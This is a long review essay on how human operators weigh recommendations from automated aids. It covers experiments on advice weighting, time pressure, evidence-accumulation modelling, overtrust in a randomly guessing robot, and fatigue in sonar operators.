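According to Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, studies typically find that people give a recommendation a mean weight of about 0.3. The mean can mislead. An operator who keeps her own answer seven times in ten and adopts the aid's the other three times also has a mean weight of 0.3, but she never averages the two answers. Love and colleagues therefore looked at each person separately. They asked 89 people, about half of them students and half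 online recruits, to estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a display. In each of about a hundred trials, participants gave an estimate with a slider, saw the computer's estimate, gave a second estimate and then saw the true answer. A fifth of the trials included no recommendation. The researchers report no deadline.

A person who averages moves their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the aid's, whatever the distance. Someone prone to self-doubt takes a distant recommendation as a sign that their own estimate was wrong, and moves a larger fraction of the way. Someone who doubts the aid takes the distance as a sign that the aid is wrong, and moves a smaller fraction. In the versions that Love and colleagues fitted, all three might move 2 points when the aid's estimate is 5 points away. At 10 points, the person who averages would move 4, the self-doubter 8 and the person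 who doubts the aid 2.8.

The aid was accurate at first, then performed poorly, then recovered. The averaging model fitted 63 of the 89 participants best in the first phase and 50 in the last. It fitted 77 best in at least one of these phases and 36 in both. The self-doubt model fitted 16 participants best in the first phase and 22 in the last, and the model of doubt in the aid fitted 10 and then 17. Hardly any participants showed either kind of doubt in both phases, so much of the switching between models may be noise in the fits.

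The fitted averaging model also covers people who always stay (a weight of 0) or always adopt (a weight of 1). The researchers did not test a model that mixes staying and adopting. The evidence against such a mixture is that the weights clustered at 0 and 1 only when the researchers followed the common practice of rounding weights below 0 up to 0 and weights above 1 down to 1. About a quarter of the weights fell outside that range, probably because a small slip of the mouse changes the weight a lot when the two estimates are close.

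The average weights resemble the results from the yes-or-no tasks. The table gives errors in percentage points. The last column is a rough calculation that weights each estimate by its precision, assuming that participants' own errors were unbiased and followed a bell curve.

| Phase | Error of first answer | Aid's error | Error of second answer | Weight of advice | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
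| Good aid | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Poor aid | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Good aid again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

Participants gave the poor aid roughly the right weight and did slightly better than either they or the aid would have done alone. They gave the good aid far too little weight, and their error was twice what it would have been if they had copied its recommendations.

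### One habit or two?

Averaging on a scale and shifting a criterion too little could be the same habit. They are easier to compare if each judgement is expressed as odds. If the operator's evidence makes a threat 3 times as likely as not, and an independent aid's evidence does the same, the combined odds are 3 × 3 = 9 to 1. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so an ideal operator adds the aid's log odds to her own and answers "threat" if the total is above zero.

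An operator who makes half the ideal shift counts the aid's log odds at half their value and her own in full. A yes-or-no answer depends only on the ratio of these two weights, so she would give the same answers if she averaged the two log odds with a weight of one third on the aid's and two thirds on her own. One third is close to 0.3, the typical weight of advice.

The match may be a coincidence, because a weight means something different on each scale. Log odds already include how reliable the aid is, so an operator who split the weight evenly would make ideal yes-or-no decisions. An estimate such as "54% orange" doesn't include the aid's reliability, so an even split loses most of the benefit of a very precise aid. Love and colleagues' participants gave the good aid about half the weight, which was much further from the ideal than the same split would have been in the dot task.

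Radiologists provide a more direct comparison because they gave their answers as probabilities. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and estimated the weight they gave each source of evidence in log odds. An ideal decision maker would give a weight of 1 to the AI's new evidence and 1 to her own, for a total of 2, while an averager's weights would add up to 1. The radiologists gave the AI 0.26 and themselves 0.87, for a total of 1.13, which is much closer to averaging than to the ideal. In a yes-or-no task, the ratio between these weights would produce less than a third of the ideal shift.

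The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. When the AI's predicted chance of disease was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, but under a model of ideal updating they should have lowered them. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their average performance. Encouraging radiologists to give the AI more weight would not stop them from treating the evidence as independent, and could make the resulting errors worse.

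Other evidence suggests that people don't consistently average advice with their own judgment. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) asked online workers questions with two possible answers, such as which of two cities a photograph showed. The workers answered on a slider that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other. After seeing advice, they noticeably changed only 34% to 54.5% of their answers, depending on the type of question and the supposed source of the advice. Dermatologists who judged whether to biopsy a skin lesion changed about 30%. Some couldn't move the slider further toward the advice because they already agreed with it and were certain. Vodrahalli and colleagues still conclude that people first decide whether to use advice and then how much.

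The tasks differed in ways that could explain the disagreement. Love and colleagues used displays that were all alike and showed the true answer after each one. The online workers answered questions that varied a good deal in difficulty, and they got no feedback on individual questions. They were also more likely to change an answer when they were unsure of it, so they did not take the advice at random. An operator who shifts her criterion does the same, because she resists the aid most when her own evidence is strongest.

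An experiment could settle the matter by having the same people judge the same scenes in two kinds of blocks. In some they would give the probability of a threat before and after the recommendation, and in others they would answer only "threat" or "clear". If people combine the recommendation with what they see in the same way in both, the weight each person gives the aid in the probability blocks should predict how far their criterion for answering "threat" shifts in the others, and they should reject recommendations mainly in scenes where they were confident. If they simply defer to the aid on some occasions, their confidence should make little difference, and their weights in the probability blocks should cluster at 0 and 1.

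Researchers could test whether operators average their own estimate with the aid's by using scenes on which the two agree. If half the scenes contain threats, and operator and aid each independently put the chance of a threat at 80%, an operator who averages would stay at 80%, while one who adds up the evidence would go to 94%. Both would answer "threat", so yes-or-no answers would not reveal the difference.

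## What does time pressure change?

Operators tend to give a good aid too little weight, so having less time to disagree with it might make them more accurate. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) found this in a simulated drone task, where participants looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. People under time pressure followed the aid more than people who had more time. Their results improved if the aid was highly reliable and got worse if it was not. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* describes the same tendency in another of Rice and Keller's experiments. People in that experiment often ignored a highly reliable aid and scored below it when they had plenty of time, but did as well as the aid or better when they were in a hurry.

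When time pressure makes an operator copy an aid, it helps her only if she would have done worse than the aid on her own. Later experiments with faces, luggage and tissue samples found smaller and less consistent effects. Some of the apparent increase in dependence on the aid has a simpler cause.

### Faces shown for two, five or ten seconds

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 online participants 78 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, but participants could take as long as they liked to answer. They answered on a six-point scale from "definitely same" to "definitely different", saw the recommendation of a simulated face recognition system, then answered again without another look at the faces. The system was right on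 92.3% of the pairs, as participants were told in the instructions.

Advice raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9% overall. The table's first-answer figures and last column are calculated from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.

| Viewing time | First answers right | Final answers right | Answers changed | Changes as a share of first errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 48% |
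| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 49% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 46% |

Cutting the viewing time from ten seconds to two reduced the accuracy of participants' first answers by 4.8 percentage points, but reduced the accuracy of their final answers by only 2.2. Even with ten seconds, their final answers were more than 12 points less accurate than the aid alone.

The title's claim of greater reliance rests mainly on the fourth column, which shows that people changed more answers after a short look. But people can only switch to the aid's answer when they disagree with it. After a short look they were wrong more often, so they disagreed more often with an aid that was usually right, as the researchers acknowledge. The share in the last column roughly allows for this, because the aid was right on 24 of every 26 pairs, so first errors were about as common as disagreements. That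 share hardly changes with viewing time. If people who disagreed with the aid had switched at the same rate after two seconds as after ten, they would still have changed 17.0% of their answers, so more frequent disagreement accounts for about three quarters of the increase. By a rough calculation, a little over 80% of final answers matched the recommendation at all three viewing times, so people didn't end up agreeing with the aid more often after a short look.

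An aid can appear to protect operators against time pressure even if they don't change how they use it. Someone who accepts a good aid's recommendation in about half of all disagreements will correct about half of any extra mistakes, whether or not time pressure caused them.

Participants' confidence affected how often they changed their answers far more than viewing time did. When the aid was wrong, they changed 33% of the answers they had marked as guesses, 15.4% of those marked "probably" and 6.7% of those marked "definitely". When it was right, the figures were almost the same (30%, 16% and 6.7%). These percentages include answers that already agreed with the aid. When the two disagreed, participants switched on roughly 70% of guesses, 43% of "probably" answers and 25% of "definitely" answers. This pattern is consistent with operators shifting their criterion rather than deferring at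 random. Still, only 73.9% of the "definitely" answers were right, so participants would have done better to follow the aid even when they felt certain.

Participants may not have noticed how little they had learned from a two-second look. Hua and colleagues found that confidence was similar across the three viewing times, although accuracy differed. Operators who feel just as sure after a shorter look have little reason to rely more on the aid.

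The most important safety question is whether people under pressure accept more of the aid's errors. Hua and colleagues found no significant increase, but each participant saw only two of the aid's errors at each viewing time. On the face pairs the aid got wrong, its advice cut the share of right answers by 44% after two seconds, 45% after five and 31% after ten. The drop was larger at the two shorter times, as the researchers had predicted, but the experiment was too small to tell whether the difference was real. In an earlier version with an easier face test, the main results were in the same direction but not significant. The researchers suspect that people did so well alone on that test that the aid had little to add.

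### When the aid is no better than the operator

Rieger and colleagues gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to search each X-ray image of luggage for a gun or knife and give an answer. An automated aid was right 85% of the time, and its recommendation appeared before the image and stayed next to it. Participants glimpsed the whole image, then uncovered it piece by piece with the mouse, which let the researchers measure how much of it each participant had searched.

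Accuracy was 90.4% with the longer time limit and 83.7% with the shorter, five-second limit, and the aid did not narrow the gap. The aid slightly lowered average accuracy, from 88.3% to 86.3%. People did not depend on it more under the shorter limit. Rieger and colleagues point out that Rice's experiments used much stronger time pressure, and that their own participants had little reason to depend on an aid less accurate than they were.

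That explanation fits the ten-second group, who would have lost accuracy by copying the aid. It fits the five-second group less well, since their sensitivity averaged 1.96, against 2.59 for the aid, on a version of d′ that lets the two evidence curves differ in width. The aid was only 85% accurate because the researchers had made it prone to false alarms, with eight false alarms and one miss in every 60 images. Half the images contained threats, so its "clear" verdicts were right 22 times out of 23 and its "threat" verdicts only 29 times out of 37. A hurried participant would have done well to accept most of the "clear" verdicts and use the time saved to check alerts.

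People did this to some extent. On harmless images, they stopped searching earlier when they had the aid. They also searched less of the harmless images under the shorter limit, even though they moved faster. The shorter limit increased misses by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4.0. Some of those misses may have come from people running out of time, because the experiment counted a missing answer as "clear". Participants with the shorter limit were 4.8 points more accurate when the weapon was in the part of the image where weapons usually appeared, while the ten-second group found weapons equally well there and elsewhere.

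The effect of time pressure also seems to depend on whether the recommendation comes before or after the inspection. Rieger and Manzey had earlier compared limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds in a similar luggage task, where people had a highly reliable aid, a less reliable aid or no aid. When the recommendation came before the inspection, all the groups did worse under the shorter limit. When it came afterwards, only the people without an aid did worse. Even the less reliable aid prevented the decline, so an aid's accuracy can't be the whole explanation. A recommendation that arrives after the inspection takes no time away from it. Hua and colleagues also used that order. In both orders, people with an aid still mostly did worse than the aid alone.

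### Pathologists with a countdown

All of these participants were students, novices or members of the public. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real system that was very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the others.

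Working alone, the pathologists were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2. The countdown's smaller effect with the AI resembles the protection that Hua and colleagues found, but the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

The countdown increased the weight that people gave the AI's estimate from 0.48 to 0.54. In the researchers' model, pathologists with more than 15 years in the job gave the estimate about 0.18 less weight than those with under five years. People who were more confident in their first estimates also gave it slightly less weight.

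Rosbach and colleagues counted cases of automation bias using a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, which matters for genetic testing. A case was counted when the pathologist's first estimate, made without AI, was on the right side of the cut-off but moved to the wrong side after they saw an AI estimate that was also on the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The average error in these cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent.

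The evidence that time pressure made errors more severe is weak. Errors varied so much from case to case that two groups of 19 could easily differ by eight points by chance, and Rosbach and colleagues report no significance test for the difference. The average increase in the AI's weight is also too small to explain it. If the AI's estimate is 40 points away from the pathologist's own, raising its weight from 0.48 to 0.54 moves the answer by only another 2.4 points. Some of the 38 reversals may not have been due to the AI, since a pathologist who estimates the same image twice, weeks apart, will sometimes give answers on different sides of a cut-off without any advice. A group who repeated the task without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

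### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from how accurate each aid was compared with the people using it. The face recognition system was right 27 percentage points more often than people working alone, so almost any increase in how often people followed it would have helped. In the luggage task, people working alone were slightly more accurate than the aid. A later experiment in the same line of research as Rice and Keller's suggests that time pressure helps only when the target is hard to find. This fits the explanation, because people can find easy targets without an aid.

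Skill matters for the same reason, since copying automated recommendations can reduce an experienced operator's accuracy more than a novice's. The pathologists' results suggest that experience also makes people less inclined to copy, but the comparison is between different people, and only two of the 28 had less than five years of experience.

The time limits also differed. Hua and colleagues limited only viewing time, while the luggage experiment set one limit for viewing and answering together. None of these studies tested the pressure of having a queue of cases waiting. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists usually feel pressed by the number of cases rather than by a time limit on each one. The closest evidence comes from a missile-planning task. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people used the automation more often under time pressure but did not clearly change how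 they solved the problem.

### A race between two answers

Accuracy alone doesn't reveal how a hurried operator uses a recommendation. Evidence accumulation models also use how long people take to answer. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) explains a simple version in which each possible answer has its own running total of evidence. The totals start at slightly random levels and grow at steady rates that depend on the scene. The first to reach a threshold determines the answer. A high threshold makes answers slower but more accurate, because the faster-growing total has time to overcome a lower start. An operator who has to answer quickly can lower the threshold and accept more mistakes.

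A recommendation could give the advised answer a head start in this race. Suppose the man in the yard has an umbrella, but the aid recommends "threat". Evidence for "clear" starts at 0 and grows by 0.6 per second, while evidence for "threat" starts at 0.2 because of the recommendation and grows by 0.4 per second. If the operator's threshold is 1, "clear" reaches it in 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 seconds and "threat" in (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2.0 seconds, so she answers correctly. If she is in a hurry and lowers her threshold to 0.5, "clear" takes 0.83 seconds and "threat" only 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, so she follows the wrong recommendation even though the scene and the advice are the same. In this example, she does so whenever her threshold is below 0.6.

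The recommendation might instead change how fast the evidence grows. For example, it could raise the rate for "threat" from 0.4 to 0.5 per second, or lower the rate for "clear" from 0.6 to 0.5. The table shows how many seconds each answer needs.

| Effect of the wrong recommendation | "Clear", threshold 1 | "Threat", threshold 1 | "Clear", threshold 0.5 | "Threat", threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
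| Gives "threat" a head start | 1.67 | 2.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Speeds up "threat" | 1.67 | 2.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Slows down "clear" | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

If neither answer has a head start, halving the threshold halves the time each takes to reach it, so the same answer finishes first. A recommendation that changed the rates enough for "threat" to finish first would therefore do so at both thresholds. In the full model, a hurried operator makes more mistakes of every kind because the random starting levels have more effect, but time pressure doesn't specifically favor the recommendation.

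### What response times reveal

*Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues) tested the model on 24 people, who each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft on a screen would pass too close to each other. They had up to eight seconds for each decision. In half the trials they had an aid that was right 90% of the time, and they lost more of their bonus for accepting a wrong recommendation than for rejecting a right one.

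Participants working alone were right 89% of the time. With the aid, they were right 94% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong, which works out to about 92% overall. That is slightly better than either the participants or the aid alone, which were about equally accurate.

The response times are evidence against the idea that a recommendation gives the recommended answer a head start. With a head start, people should have been faster when the advice was right, but they took 2.08 seconds with right advice and 2.03 seconds without any. When the advice was wrong, correct answers took 2.48 seconds, compared with 2.02 seconds on matching trials without the aid. If the wrong answer had a head start, people would reach it first on some trials where the correct answer was slow to come, so the remaining correct answers would be faster on average, not slower.

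Strickland and colleagues fitted the model and found that advice mainly slowed the growth of evidence for the opposite answer and only slightly sped it up for the recommended one. They found no support for a version in which advice shifted the thresholds, which is mathematically the same as a head start, so the data from this task favour an effect on the rate at which evidence grows.

This pattern is fairly safe because advice that only slows down the opposing answer can't produce a decision without evidence from the scene. But it may depend on the aid being no better than the operator. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports a similar aircraft experiment with aids that were right 75% or 95% of the time. People treated the 75% aid's recommendations mostly as advice, but counted the 95% aid's recommendations directly as evidence, and those who trusted that aid more did so to a greater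 extent. Here too, correct answers were slower when the advice was wrong.

### Less time to look, or less time to answer

If advice affects rates, limiting viewing time should have different effects from limiting answering time. A shorter look gives the operator weaker evidence, but the recommendation is as strong as before. Suppose a wrong recommendation lowers the rate for "clear" by 0.1. After a long look at the man with the umbrella, the rates might be 0.6 for "clear" and 0.4 for "threat". The advice lowers "clear" to 0.5, which is still the higher rate, so the operator answers correctly. After a glimpse, the rates might be 0.54 and 0.46. The same advice lowers "clear" to 0.44, so "threat" reaches the threshold first, wherever it is set.

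Wrong advice should be harder to resist after a short look. Hua and colleagues' results fit this, but the aid made only two errors at each viewing time. Their participants also answered once before seeing the advice, and a single race doesn't describe that procedure. When the operator can see the scene well but must answer quickly, the model predicts more errors overall but no greater influence from the recommendation. The luggage results are compatible with this, since accuracy fell by a similar amount with and without the aid. Strickland and colleagues did not vary the time limit, and their participants had eight seconds but usually needed about two, so nobody was under much time pressure.

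A strict deadline could also lead operators to accept wrong advice because they run out of time to reject it. Participants took nearly half a second longer to resist wrong advice than to answer correctly without advice. The average delay across all scenes was only about a tenth of a second because the aid was usually right, but the delay occurs mainly in the scenes where operators most need to overrule the aid. Strickland and colleagues warn that using an imperfect aid can take too much time when decisions are urgent, though they expect an aid that reliably points to the right part of a picture to save time.

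The system also needs a rule for what happens when the operator doesn't answer. In the warehouse, the aid might wrongly label a burglar "clear". If the door stays unlocked unless she acts, he gets in while she is still deciding.

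## When do operators follow a recommendation that is wrong?

Operators often follow wrong recommendations when they are unsure of what they saw and cannot tell how accurate the aid is. This can happen even without a deadline. In a simulated drone task in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants usually changed their answer when a robot disagreed, although its advice was random.

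### A robot that guessed

Participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings, each for 650 milliseconds. Four carried a checkmark, which meant enemies, and four carried a tilde, which meant civilian allies. One of the pictures then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried, with no time limit for answering. The task tested memory more than the ability to spot a weapon.

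After answering, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received the robot's judgement. They answered and rated their confidence again, then chose whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times and never learned whether they had been right. The robot had told them that it was programmed to process such images, that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. In fact, it could not process images, and it disagreed with the first answer on half the trials regardless of whether that answer was right.

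Holbrook and colleagues wanted participants to take the task seriously, so they first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The first experiment took place in a laboratory and the second online.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 US adults |
| First answers right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
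| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Initial confidence of those who held firm | 66 | 67 |
| Initial confidence of those who switched | 49 | 50 |

This fall in accuracy is only for trials where the robot disagreed. When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so accuracy over all 12 trials of the first experiment fell less, from 72% to about 63%.

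Some of the reversals corrected mistakes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a change as over-reliance only if the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. The figures for the first experiment imply that when the robot disagreed, participants changed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they had some sense of which answers were weak. If they had changed the same number of answers at random, they would have been right on 46% of the trials where the robot disagreed, instead of 54%.

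As in face matching, people switched more often when they were unsure. When the robot agreed with them, their confidence rose by an average of 16 points, even though it agreed at random and so its agreement was no evidence that they were right. When it disagreed and they kept their answer, their confidence fell by 8 or 9 points. *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness* also reports higher confidence when people's decisions matched the advice (an average of 70) than when they didn't (56), whether or not the adviser seemed trustworthy.

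Participants also followed advice to change "enemy" to "ally" more readily than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice to harm someone may therefore be less persuasive than bad advice to hold back, which could make operators miss a threat in a security job.

The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference. In the first experiment, about half the participants sat near a life-sized humanoid robot and the others saw it projected on a screen, and both groups reversed their answers about equally often. Human likeness had a small effect in the second experiment, which seems to have come mostly from conversation, with human shape contributing very little. People reversed 67.9% of their answers when an animated humanoid disagreed, 68.9% when the adviser was a talking machine without a human form, and 65.1% when the same machine gave its judgements in a text box.

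People's opinion of the robot's ability mattered more. On a five-point scale, participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 and their own 2.9, and those who rated the robot further above themselves switched more often. But they gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly because they had followed it.

### Was it overtrust?

Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust. It fits Lee and See's definition, trust that exceeds what the system can do, because the robot had no ability to identify threats. Participants did not know this, so their overtrust does not prove that they reasoned badly. However, Holbrook and colleagues argue that participants might have concluded that the robot was faulty, since it said it could make mistakes and then disagreed with them half the time.

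The disagreements were weaker evidence than they seem. A formula in Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, gives the share of trials on which two independent judges agree:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b),

where a and b are the probabilities that each is right. With a 72% accurate participant and a 90% accurate robot, this is 0.72 × 0.90 + 0.28 × 0.10 = 0.68. Even a very good robot would therefore disagree on about 32% of trials, or 4 in 12. The random robot disagreed on 6. Six disagreements are only about 2.2 times as likely with a random robot as with a 90% accurate one. For the less accurate participants in the second experiment, the ratio is about 1.4.

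Suppose a participant in the first experiment began by thinking the robot was equally likely to be 90% accurate or no better than chance. After 12 trials, she should still see a 31% chance that it was 90% accurate, and expect it to be right about 62% of the time. She should then switch to its answer whenever she thinks her own is less than 62% likely to be right. A participant who began 80% sure that the robot was 90% accurate should still expect it to be right about 76% of the time, which is more often than the average participant was. Switching away from shaky answers was therefore not clearly irrational. We don't know whether people switched more than their beliefs justified, because they did not estimate how often the robot was right, and a confidence rating of 50 out of 100 need not mean a 50% chance of being right.

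With more experience, people can recognize a poor adviser even if nobody tells them the right answers. Pescetelli and Yeung asked people which of two boxes contained more dots and gave them four virtual advisers, two who were right 80% of the time and two who were right 60%. Each adviser appeared about 100 times. Participants who got no feedback on individual trials were still influenced more by the accurate advisers. Pescetelli and Yeung think people treat an adviser's agreement with them as a sign of accuracy, and give it more weight when they are confident in their own answer.

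This method fails if the adviser shares the participant's errors. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied agreement and accuracy separately. Without feedback, participants rated advisers who agreed with them more often as more competent, whether or not those advisers were more accurate. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* also found that without feedback, people partly used agreement as a substitute for accuracy, but with feedback they strongly preferred accurate advisers. If an aid mistook the same umbrellas for rifles as the warehouse operator did, it would seem better to her than it is. Those shared errors would not show up as reversals either, because her first answer would already match the wrong advice.

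Feedback can help people discount a useless aid. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 36 students sorted shapes into two categories, with two seconds for each answer and feedback after every trial. One aid was right 82% of the time and another 50%. Wrong recommendations from the better aid clearly lowered accuracy, while those from the useless aid had no significant effect.

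The analysis probably understates the harm done by the better aid's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues excluded four people who were wrong on more than half of the hard trials where that aid was wrong, and these may have been the people who followed it most. In a second experiment, the aids alternated at random, and wrong recommendations lowered accuracy on the hard shapes. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants had trouble telling the good aid from the useless one.

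Holbrook and colleagues' participants received no feedback and did not have hundreds of trials, so the results are only weak evidence that people defer irrationally to machines. They are good evidence, though, that operators who are free to overrule an aid may still be misled by a useless one. A confident introduction was enough for the robot to influence participants, even though it admitted it could be wrong and the imagined scenario involved the deaths of children.

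### Wrong cues on the seabed

Trained operators who could keep examining the picture accepted fewer wrong recommendations. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 active-duty military personnel trained to find threats in sonar scans of the ocean floor. An automated aid circled each object it classed as a likely target, and the operator accepted or rejected the recommendation. Operators could zoom in, measure objects and take up to three hours per session, so they were under little time pressure.

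Smith and colleagues measured two kinds of error:

misuse = wrong cues accepted ÷ wrong cues seen

disuse = 1 − (right cues accepted ÷ right cues seen)

Both formulas cover only objects that the aid marked. Neither captures a threat that an operator overlooked because the aid had not marked it.

The participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and did four sessions, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., about 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. Each participant did one session without the aid, either the first or the second, while still alert. The aid's accuracy is secret, but it stayed the same throughout.

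| | Alert, no aid | Alert, with aid | After midnight, with aid | Next morning, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Misuse | – | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Disuse | – | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Minutes taken | 89 | 103 | 84 | 73 |
| Match between confidence and accuracy | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | – | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

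The aid did not noticeably improve detection when people were alert. Fatigue did not reduce their hit rate or clearly change how often they accepted right or wrong cues. The false alarm rate was high (73% to 82%), partly because of how Smith and colleagues calculated it. An operator got credit for rejecting a wrong cue or correctly labelling another type of target, but not for ignoring one of the many rocks on the seabed. The rate therefore can't be compared with those from other experiments.

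Operators became worse at judging their own performance as they tired. The table's "match" score measures how well confidence ratings separate hits from false alarms. A score of 1 means every hit got a higher rating than every false alarm, and 0.5 means the ratings separated them no better than chance. The score fell from 0.75 to 0.70 because tired operators grew more confident in their false alarms. On a five-point scale, their average confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5, while their confidence in hits stayed at about 3.6. In real missions, commanders use such ratings to decide which resources to send to investigate or neutralize a suspected threat, so they could waste resources on false alarms that operators rated too confidently.

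Trust in the aid also fell, although operators kept accepting its cues about as often. Fatigue may not have caused the drop in trust, because the tired sessions came last, when operators had seen many more of the aid's false cues. The experiment also can't show that the aid protected tired operators, because nobody worked without it when tired. Smith and colleagues think expertise and practice are more likely explanations for the steady hit rate, partly because operators in their earlier study kept up their performance through a sleepless night without an aid.

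The misuse and disuse figures are rough. Each scan contained only five targets of the main type, so rejecting one correct cue raised an operator's disuse rate by at least 20 percentage points. The misuse figure may also include mistakes that operators would have made without the aid, because they gave no answer before seeing the cue.

Still, 21% to 27% is far below the 53% of right answers that Holbrook and colleagues' students gave up. Training may explain part of the difference, but so may the chance to check the advice. In the drone task, the symbols had gone by the time the robot gave its opinion, so the students had nothing to check. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, novices chose between plans for unmanned vehicles and could inspect the information behind the aid's recommendation. They rejected roughly 65% to 76% of wrong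 recommendations, not much less than the trained sonar operators did. Their trust differed clearly between an aid that was right 90% of the time and one that was right 65% of the time, but the share of wrong advice they rejected differed much less.

### Too much for a bad aid, too little for a good one

One habit can lead people both to follow a random robot and to give accurate aids too little weight, although these findings seem to conflict. Suppose an operator who is right 72.1% of the time treats every aid as the students in the first drone experiment treated the robot. When the aid disagrees with her, she gives up 53% of her right answers and 72% of her wrong ones. If her errors and the aid's are independent, the results are as follows.

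| Aid's accuracy | Operator's final accuracy | Wrong advice replaces her right answer, per 1,000 scenes | She rejects right advice, per 1,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 192 | 39 |
| 70% | 75% | 115 | 55 |
| 90% | 86% | 38 | 71 |

With the random aid, the operator does worse than she would alone, mostly because she follows it when it is wrong. With the aid that is right 90% of the time, she does much better than she would alone but worse than if she had always followed it, and most of her avoidable errors come from rejecting correct recommendations. If she uses an aid in this way, she does worse than she would alone when it is right less than about 66% of the time, and worse than the aid alone when it is right more than about 81% of the time. Between those limits, she and the aid together do better than either would alone.

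Operators adjust to the quality of an aid, but often too little or too late. In Love and colleagues' study, participants gave a poor aid about the right weight and a good one far too little. When the good aid suddenly became inaccurate, participants had no feedback yet to show the change, and they gave its first estimate after the change an average weight of 0.50, only slightly less than the 0.59 they had given the previous estimate.

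The operator in the table may rely too much or too little on the 90% aid, depending on how these terms are defined. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" for the misuse of a single recommendation and "under-reliance" for the disuse of one, so by its definitions she both over-relies and under-relies on the aid.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* compares how often a person follows an aid when the two disagree with how often a well-informed, rational decision maker would. The operator relies too much on the random aid, following it in 58% of disagreements when she should never do so, and too little on the 90% aid, following it in 68% when she should nearly always do so. The framework also distinguishes between performance lost by following an aid too often or too seldom and performance lost by following it in the wrong scenes. A general warning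 against overtrust addresses only how often she follows an aid. If it made her more sceptical of every aid, it would help her with the random one but make her less accurate with the 90% one.

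## Does it matter whether the advice comes from a person, a robot or software?

The source of a recommendation matters mainly because it changes how accurate people expect the advice to be. Students in one experiment expected a computer program to make fewer than a third as many errors as a person. But when researchers attributed advice of about the same quality to different sources, people followed it about equally often.

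### High expectations of machines

Before the camouflaged-soldier task, Dzindolet and colleagues told half of the students that a computer program would help them by scanning each slide for signs of a person. They told the other half to expect the previous participant's answers. Both groups learned that their aid was imperfect, then predicted how many errors it would make in 200 slides. On average, students expected 14 errors from the program (93% accuracy) and 46 from the previous participant (77% accuracy).

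When half the scenes contain threats, an operator who believed these figures should shift her criterion about twice as far for the program's recommendation as for the person's. The ideal shift is then proportional to the log odds that the recommendation is right, which are ln(0.93 / 0.07) = 2.6 for the program and ln(0.77 / 0.23) = 1.2 for the person. This would be a large effect of the label, but a reasonable one if she knew nothing else about the aid.

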